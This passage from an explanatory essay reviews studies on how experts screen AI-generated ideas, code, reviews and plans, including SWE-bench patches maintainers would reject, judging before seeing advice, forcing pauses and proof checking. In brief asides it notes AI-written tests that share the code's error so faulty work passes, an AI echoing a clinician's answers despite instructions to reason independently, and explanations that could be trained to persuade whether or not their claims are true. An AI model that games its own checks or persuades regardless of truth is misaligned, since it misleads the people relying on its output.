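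| Average score (1–10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before the experiments | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. With so few ideas, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores also fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is too large to be chance. On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.9 points and the human ideas lost almost nothing.

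Chance probably explains part of this fall. The 24 AI ideas had first scored about half a point higher on expected effectiveness than the average AI idea in the first study, and a group that scores unusually well once tends to score closer to the average the next time. Even if this accounts for the full half point, more than a point of the fall remains unexplained.

Si and colleagues looked for the explanation in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers who read only a proposal often simply assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers who saw results could check this, and some found that a method hardly improved on a much simpler one. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

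A careful reader could have caught some of these problems earlier. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another impressed reviewers with a plan to have native speakers evaluate the output, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas, usually to save time and money. Excluding those six from the analysis barely changed the gap.

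The first study suggests why reviewers missed such things. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting they found a proposal and only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. They apparently rewarded ideas that sounded promising, which the AI system was good at producing.

For individual ideas, the early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For overall scores, it was −0.09 and 0.16. These are rough estimates. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, an organisation that chose which ideas to fund using the early scores would have had little reason to expect better results than from choosing at random.

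Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer models may well have better ideas. But the reviewers' difficulty has less to do with the model, since they were no better at predicting which human ideas would work.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Two sensible people may use a ten-point scale for "effectiveness" differently. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set a task with a definite answer. They asked researchers which of two methods had won on most of the benchmarks used to compare them in published papers. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people on each pair, all of whom worked on the topic or had read widely about it. Each judgement took about nine minutes.

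The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic gave 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified those researchers from the same 45 answers, so that figure overstates the accuracy anyone could have achieved by choosing a researcher for each topic in advance. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and that could look up related papers, was right on 64.4%.

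The sample is small, so the experts' true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. The pairs also seem to have been harder than most, since the same system was right on 77% of a much larger set. The ideas came from published research, so the result is about experts' foresight in general rather than their response to machine-written proposals.

The experts often preferred the more mathematically complex of two methods even when it had performed worse. This matters for judging AI-generated options because a language model can easily add complexity to any proposal, just as it can add polished prose.

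Researchers get slow and one-sided feedback on such predictions, partly because failed methods often go unpublished. A model can learn from far more outcomes than a person will see. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners, taken from 724 public leaderboards.

### What agreement between experts can show

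For many proposals nobody will ever run the experiment, and the only available check on an expert is another expert. This check works better in one direction than the other. If two experts give different answers to a question with two possible answers, one of them is wrong. So if they agree on a share A of the questions, their average accuracy can be at most

(1 + A) / 2

They would reach that maximum only if they never made the same mistake. If instead each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

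a² + (1 − a)²

and a can be worked out from how often they agree.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four people scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher from each pair preferred the same one of two proposals on the same question.

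Before discussion, the researchers' choices matched 53% of the time. If one proposal really is better, their average accuracy can't be above 76.5% at that level of agreement, and it would be about 62% if their errors were independent. If the researchers valued different things, they weren't making errors, but a manager who asked one of them to choose would still get an answer that depended heavily on which researcher it was.

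Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. If their errors were independent, 68% agreement would correspond to 80% accuracy. There were only 65 such comparisons, and agreement can't show that the confident researchers were right, but confidence seems more informative once a colleague has had a chance to challenge it. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

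Agreement was also low in the first Stanford study. The researchers split the reviewers into two halves, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half placed those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the best and worst ideas should have been the easiest to tell apart. On the same measure, reviewers at two AI conferences, who read finished papers with results, agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time.

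High agreement is much weaker evidence, because experts can share a mistake. The way agreement is counted can also inflate it. In the prediction task, the experts' answers matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but each person's own vote counts toward that majority. If five people answered by tossing coins, all five would match with probability 1/16, four with probability 5/16, and only three with probability 10/16, so on average 69% of them would be in the majority. The experts agreed only slightly more than that, and their majority was right about half the time.

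### Choosing experiments when results come quickly

The experts did badly when they had a written description and a few minutes. Researchers at work can usually run a small experiment, look at the result and think again. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied this kind of judgement, which they call experimental taste, in *TasteVal*.

The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting data to train a model on. At least two experts attempted each problem. The experts described an experiment, and an AI coding agent, the same one for everyone, wrote the code, ran it and reported the outcome. The experts then decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Twenty language models later did the same job with the same agent.

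Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt by the computing time needed to reach a given score. A model that reached the same score in half the time was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including computing, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

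The experts were choosing their own experiments, so the result does not show how well they would screen the model's. But it does make such screening harder to justify. If the model is better at choosing experiments, an expert who vetoes its proposals has to correctly identify the cases where it is wrong. A physician who overrides a more accurate diagnostic system has the same problem.

The strongest experts had one advantage that would help with those exceptions. They first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run), so it had less basis for telling a real gain from noise. Someone reviewing a model's research could therefore start with the improvements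 that appear in only one run.

These problems were also unusually easy to work on, because each had a clear score that took minutes to compute and someone else had already decided that the problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scores, so their efficiency might have fallen as much without them. But both humans and models probably look better on problems like these than they would when choosing a line of research for the next two years.

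### Code that has passed its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often experts find fault with code that has passed automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared software project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed patches for real bugs in these projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for coding models.

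Maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original fault, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The last two are functional failures that the tests should have caught. If the maintainers were right, they found faults that automated screening had missed, as expert reviewers are supposed to do.

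LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that METR also mixed in the human-written patches that originally fixed the same faults, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. If the projects' original decisions are treated as correct, that is a false rejection rate of 32%. The true rate may be lower, because a project's standards can rise and a maintainer may reasonably reject a patch today that a colleague accepted years ago.

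METR allowed for this strictness by dividing the approval rate for AI patches by the rate for human ones. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure would be 34/68, or 50%. Without the human patches for comparison, a reader would have blamed the AI for every rejection, including those a good human patch would also have received.

Nobody independently checked the maintainers' objections, and it isn't obvious how anyone could check all of them. There is a definite answer to whether a patch breaks other code, but how well it is written depends partly on who will have to maintain it, so the maintainer's opinion is close to being the standard for judging that.

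The human patches were also short, averaging about 17 lines, so the maintainers were judging fixes to fairly contained faults. An earlier METR exercise used changes of more than 500 lines. A maintainer choosing among ten versions of a change that size could not read each one as carefully.

### Criticism of scientific papers

AI tools also criticize papers, and authors and editors must decide which criticisms to take seriously. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the journals' own referees and some by three AI models. They divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching fields rated them, spending nine or ten minutes on each.

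The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the importance of the correct ones and, for those that mattered at all, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a measure that combined the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did about as well as that referee. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated referee, but more of their correct ones were important and well supported.

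The conditions somewhat favoured the models. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the referees averaged almost nine each and had no reason to leave out small points. The models also had to support each objection with quotations, which probably helped them on evidence.

The incorrect criticisms matter most to an author deciding what to do with an AI review. The scientists described 16 recurring weaknesses that the human referees did not share. Three accounted for most of the errors: the models misunderstood the usual methods of a specialised field, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or treated a minor issue as a serious one. A specialist is well placed to notice the first of these, unlike someone from a neighbouring field.

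This study used the scientists' own ratings as the standard, so a wrong criticism counted as correct if it convinced the scientist who read it. The results show what experts accept from an AI reviewer and why they reject the rest, but they can't show how often the experts were fooled.

Using the journals' or conferences' decisions as the standard would not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2014 and 2021. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers the other accepted. The committees were therefore recognising real differences between papers, but whether a paper near the borderline was accepted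 depended largely on who read it.

### When the tool explains its verdict

Organisations that receive hundreds of submissions may ask an AI tool which ones to reject. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes a field experiment on this by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 non-expert volunteers screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

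Screeners who had the AI's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. They were also significantly more likely to follow the advice if it came with a rationale.

The tool mainly made decisions more consistent on fairly objective criteria, such as whether a project was technically feasible. Its rationale was especially influential on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an entry or how well it fitted the competition's goals, and Lane and colleagues warned that screeners could accept the tool's account uncritically. Screeners also have the least to check a rationale against when the criterion is subjective. Spitzer's radiologists benefited from step-by-step reasoning, but they could compare it with the scan, whereas a screener has nothing similar to check a fluent explanation of why a project lacks quality.

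The Harvard Business School AI Institute presents the extra rejections as a sign of rigour. They could be, if the unaided screeners were too lenient, but they could equally be good projects rejected by mistake. There was no record of how the entries later turned out to show which explanation is right.

### Recognising machine authorship

Other studies test whether people can recognize AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies published in 2025 and 2026, 17 of which found no convincing evidence that people did better than chance. Average accuracy was 58% for text that readers use to judge someone's competence, such as personal statements and academic manuscripts.

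Some experienced readers do better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate up to 100 essays each. Given one essay that detection software classed as AI-written and one it classed as human-written, the officers would have rated the first as more likely to be machine-written about 70% of the time.

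Detecting AI writing is a different skill from judging quality, and it can interfere with that judgement. The officers gave lower marks to essays they believed an AI had written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for measures of essay quality. The programme prohibited AI writing, so some officers may have meant to penalise it. In several of the studies that Ramos reviewed, evaluators had the opposite bias and thought the machine's documents were better. And if a tool has written all ten of the plans an expert is judging, even perfect detection would give the same result for each of them.

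## What helps experts reject poor options and keep the skill to do so?

In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's output before forming their own view, and nothing made them check it. Researchers have tried to change both conditions, usually with single recommendations rather than lists. They have to measure how often people reject good advice as well as bad, because a procedure that increases one may also increase the other.

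### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is for experts to write down their own answer before they see the machine's, and then decide whether to change it. This gives them something to compare the machine's answer with, and keeps that answer from affecting what they notice on their first look. But they may become attached to their own answer once they have written it down.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing an AI's assessments to 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's assessment and could then revise them.

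*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI advice was sound for six scenarios and contained a central mistake for the other six.

| Share of correct answers | Advice right, AI seen first | Advice right, own judgement first | Advice wrong, AI seen first | Advice wrong, own judgement first |
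|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists, on findings that experts seldom dispute | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Trainee teachers | 66.2% | 65.2% | 37.3% | 53.5% |

In both experiments, people who judged before seeing the advice did better when the advice was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Only the teachers' 16-point gain is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Whether judging first helps depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose it lowers accuracy by x percentage points when the machine is right and raises it by y points when the machine is wrong. Judging first then improves overall accuracy only if the machine's own accuracy is below y / (x + y). That limit is about 94% for the teachers and 67% for the radiologists, though both figures are rough because x is so uncertain. The AI in the veterinary study was right on 94% of all findings, so judging first had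 little chance of helping there. Overall, the radiologists who judged first were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. Even that comparison needs care, because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time.

After committing to a diagnosis, the radiologists made little use of the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, a number equal to 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. They also rated the AI less useful than the other group did. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people who reverse a decision feel more regret about it, even when the result is better. The trainee teachers were more willing to change their answers, and moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of cases where the advice was sound.

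Judging first did not take the radiologists longer. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image on average.

A stricter version shows the machine's answer only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports a test in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct. Their overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary advice.

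Whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first made little difference in a trial with 70 clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in the preprint *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a system in which a clinician and an AI each diagnosed a case. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when theirs did. The gap between the two orders could easily be chance.

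That trial also found that the clinician's answers could influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the AI did, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. This happened even though the developers had told the AI to reason independently. Anyone who wants a second opinion from a model is therefore better off keeping their own answer out of the prompt until it has responded.

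An expert who is about to read ten plans can't write a full plan for each, but they could note beforehand what a good plan must contain, roughly what it should cost and where such projects usually fail. The notes would give them the kind of expectation that fire commanders get from acting on their own judgement, but none of these experiments tested this approach.

### Making people pause

Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted three of these functions to AI advice and tested them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute.

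A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
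| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong advice. But accuracy across all cases barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without the pauses. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than just waiting.

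People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, the more they trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. So a company that picks the review tool its staff prefer could end up with the one that lets through the most errors.

The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys demanding thought. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, people who enjoy it more improved from 2% to 11% on the AI's mistakes, while those who enjoy it less went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Experts may be more motivated when the work is their own, but they also do much more of it and may tire of the interruptions.

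*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make people pause and think about an AI's plan. The 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that first listed the steps it proposed to follow. Before seeing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out what would happen if one important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

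The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. In interviews, however, users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so people's impressions of a remedy again failed to match its effect.

Making people pause before they accept an option can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites work in which such forcing functions made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop attending to them. Someone screening ten plans might think carefully about the first plan's assumptions but answer the same question by habit for the tenth, so it may be better to ask it only about the two or three plans that survive a first reading.

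### When explanations help

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely read an AI's explanations closely enough to find the step where it went wrong. People instead form a general idea of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation makes it seem more competent. They then agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong. In several studies the paper cites, people who received advice with explanations made worse decisions when the AI was wrong than they would have made alone.

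The MIT Solve screeners also followed advice more often when it came with a rationale, but Spitzer's radiologists, who could check the reasoning against a scan, became more accurate.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, describes training a language model to write explanations based on what people decide after reading them. Developers usually train models to write explanations that please readers or help the model reach the right answer. Volunteers read short texts, with hints about features to look for, and made 21,263 judgements about whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers used these judgements to train a small model to predict how people would respond to a given text and hint. They then trained a language model to write hints that, according to this predictor, would lead people to the right answer.

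In a new experiment with 1,277 volunteers, people were right 63.8% of the time with these hints and 50.2% of the time with no hints. With five other kinds of hint, including some trained on readers' preferences, they were right between 51% and 55% of the time. The method worked about as well when people guessed an American politician's party from a speech.

The gain came mostly from AI-written texts. For those texts, fewer than 40% of the ordinary hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with 81% of the trained hints. The trained hints therefore favored the right answer much more often, and readers may have improved by following better advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. When a language model did the original task instead of a person, it was right 76.4% of the time, well above people with the best hints.

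The training also needs a reference standard for thousands of examples, which few organisations have for plans or research ideas. If developers rewarded agreement instead of correct decisions, the same method would produce explanations that were better at persuading people, whether or not the claims were correct.

### Looking for failure on purpose

Explanations and pauses leave experts to think of what could be wrong, and Klein's premortem is an exercise devoted to doing so. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, a team sets out its plan and then imagines that the plan has been carried out and ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down all the reasons it failed. A facilitator then goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

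The premortem method relies on research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. People also tend to voice fewer doubts as their organisation commits to a plan, but a premortem gives them permission to object because the leader has asked them to find fault.

Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem without citing a trial of it. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested it and found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising the plan did. This effect is useful if people start out overconfident. But the finding doesn't show that a premortem lowers confidence more in bad plans than in good ones, which it would need to do to help someone choose among plans.

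A premortem on each of ten plans would take a team most of a morning. It might be better to run a single premortem on the whole list, imagining that all ten plans failed for the same reason. Plans from the same model often share an error, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

An AI critic can help experts reject poor options by listing possible flaws. Judging whether a particular objection is sound is often easier than searching a plan for faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary identified about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

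McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an LLM critic partly on programs containing errors that people had inserted. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported problems that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

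False alarms matter more as tools improve and produce fewer poor plans. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are poor, and a critic raises a serious objection to 80% of the poor plans and 20% of the good ones. It will object to 8 poor plans and 18 good ones. An expert who followed every objection would reject 18 good plans to avoid 8 poor ones, so the critic is useful only if the expert can tell which objections are sound.

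The critic also misses two poor plans, and an expert may assume they are safe because the critic didn't flag them. If the same model wrote the plans, it may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. A critic from another developer may do better, though models from different developers also share many errors. A second human expert may likewise miss errors if they have the same blind spots as the first.

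### Checking instead of judging

The result of an independent check doesn't depend on how convincing the option is. A programmer can run a test. An accountant can compare a total with the ledger, as Maya did with her Excel reports. Someone reviewing a building plan can phone the permit office.

The check has to be independent of the candidate as well as of the expert. Suppose a shop asks a model for a program that discounts orders over £100, and the program also discounts orders of exactly £100. If the model also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake, in which case the program will pass. A person who writes a test for an order of exactly £100 will catch the mistake.

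Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so faulty programs can still pass, as Stroebl and colleagues found. Writing good tests also takes time and skill.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case. A human or AI writes a precise claim and its proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Readers have to trust the checker and understand the claim, but they don't have to follow the proof or trust its author.

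If a check rejects every invalid proof, a mathematician can let a model generate 10,000 attempts without worrying that a persuasive but invalid one will get through, however rare valid proofs are. A human screener who rejects 99% of invalid proofs could still accept about 100 invalid ones from those 10,000 attempts.

### Did anyone ask for the right thing?

A proof establishes only the formal claim, which may be weaker than its author intended. Suppose a program must sort a list of numbers, but the engineer requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

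Such omissions are easy to see in a sorting program but much harder in a hospital's rules for allocating beds. To find them, an expert has to know what the result is for.

Experts may still find problems with an AI-generated proof after a computer has checked it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests.

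A proof checker can't check whether the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. It also can't determine who deserves credit, which depends on the history of the ideas. People also had to be clear that the proof resolved only half of a famous prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Most plans contain only a few claims that anyone could prove or test, but an expert can separate those from the rest. If a plan for a new factory depends on a delivery date, a building permit and a forecast of demand, the expert can confirm the date with the supplier and the permit with the council, then use their judgement on the forecast.

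### Does relying on AI wear skill away?

When a remedy takes over part of an expert's work, the expert gets less practice at it. The best-known evidence that this might matter comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

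The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on, so doctors did not choose which patients to examine unaided. But the main comparison is between two periods with different patients, and every centre introduced the AI, so none could serve as a control. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centres carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

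If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to it pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off, rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. That habit could reverse within weeks, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell. Either explanation would be a problem for a hospital whose system suddenly failed, but retraining would take much more work if the doctors had lost the skill.

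The evidence is also about finding polyps rather than judging suggestions. An expert who reviews AI-generated plans all day gets plenty of practice at reviewing. But their experience of making plans and seeing them go wrong, which taught them what to look for, may fade.

### What beginners learn when AI helps

The risk is greater for beginners, who may never acquire the skill. In their 1980 report for the Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus warned designers of training aids against sophisticated devices that improve a student's performance at one stage but "impede advancement to a higher stage", or even push the student back to a lower one.

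In their model, competent performers improve by living with the results of their own choices. If a tool makes the choice, the learner may perform better that day but miss the experience that leads to proficiency. The brothers drew this warning from their theory and did not test it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had to complete two short programming tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant for help, including finished code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

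The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. So the AI group learned considerably less and saved little or no time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers need this skill to reject bad code from an AI. Those without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them themselves, which probably taught them something about debugging.

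How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who handed over the whole task, or relied on the AI to fix their errors, typically scored below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only conceptual questions, typically scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious already. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted for months.

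Still, the pattern fits Maya's experience of making progress only when she asked ChatGPT to teach her the steps. It also gives some support to the Dreyfus warning, although the experiment measured about an hour of learning and the warning is about stages that take years.

### Rebuilding apprenticeship

Rousse and Scapini worry that there will soon be fewer beginners to teach. They cite research that found employment in AI-exposed work has fallen most at the entry level, while senior jobs have been comparatively stable, though economists dispute the cause. Companies that stop hiring juniors save money now, but in ten years they may have nobody who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

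One proposal is AI-calibrated apprenticeship, in which learners use AI from the start, but under a human mentor and in ways meant to build judgement. A novice accountant, for example, would do some reconciliations by hand. The novice would then compare the AI's reconciliations with examples whose answers are known, hear from a mentor why a particular one is inadequate, and practise working out how it went wrong.

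Organisations would support this by protecting junior roles from cuts and building them around limited assignments with real consequences. Staff would routinely review juniors' work, share a library of AI failures and meet to compare their judgements. They would also agree on fixed routines for verifying the AI's output before anyone relies on it.

Rousse and Scapini report no tests of these proposals. Comparing AI output with known answers has the most support from other research, because it provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. It also lets learners discover good candidates they wrongly rejected, which ordinary work seldom does. The advice to ask for steps and explanations fits the pattern that Shen and Tamkin observed, but testing it would require a trial in which researchers tell some learners to work that way and others not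 to.

The library of failures is less certain to help. Its entries may go out of date when a new model makes different mistakes, and seeing only failures could teach novices to reject too much. Including sound outputs that looked wrong at first would reduce that risk.

An employer could test the whole scheme fairly cheaply by randomly assigning new staff to the apprenticeship or to ordinary AI-assisted work. After a year, both groups would judge the same 100 AI-generated plans, about half of them with known faults. The share of poor plans each group accepted and the share of good plans it rejected would show whether the apprenticeship had improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious.
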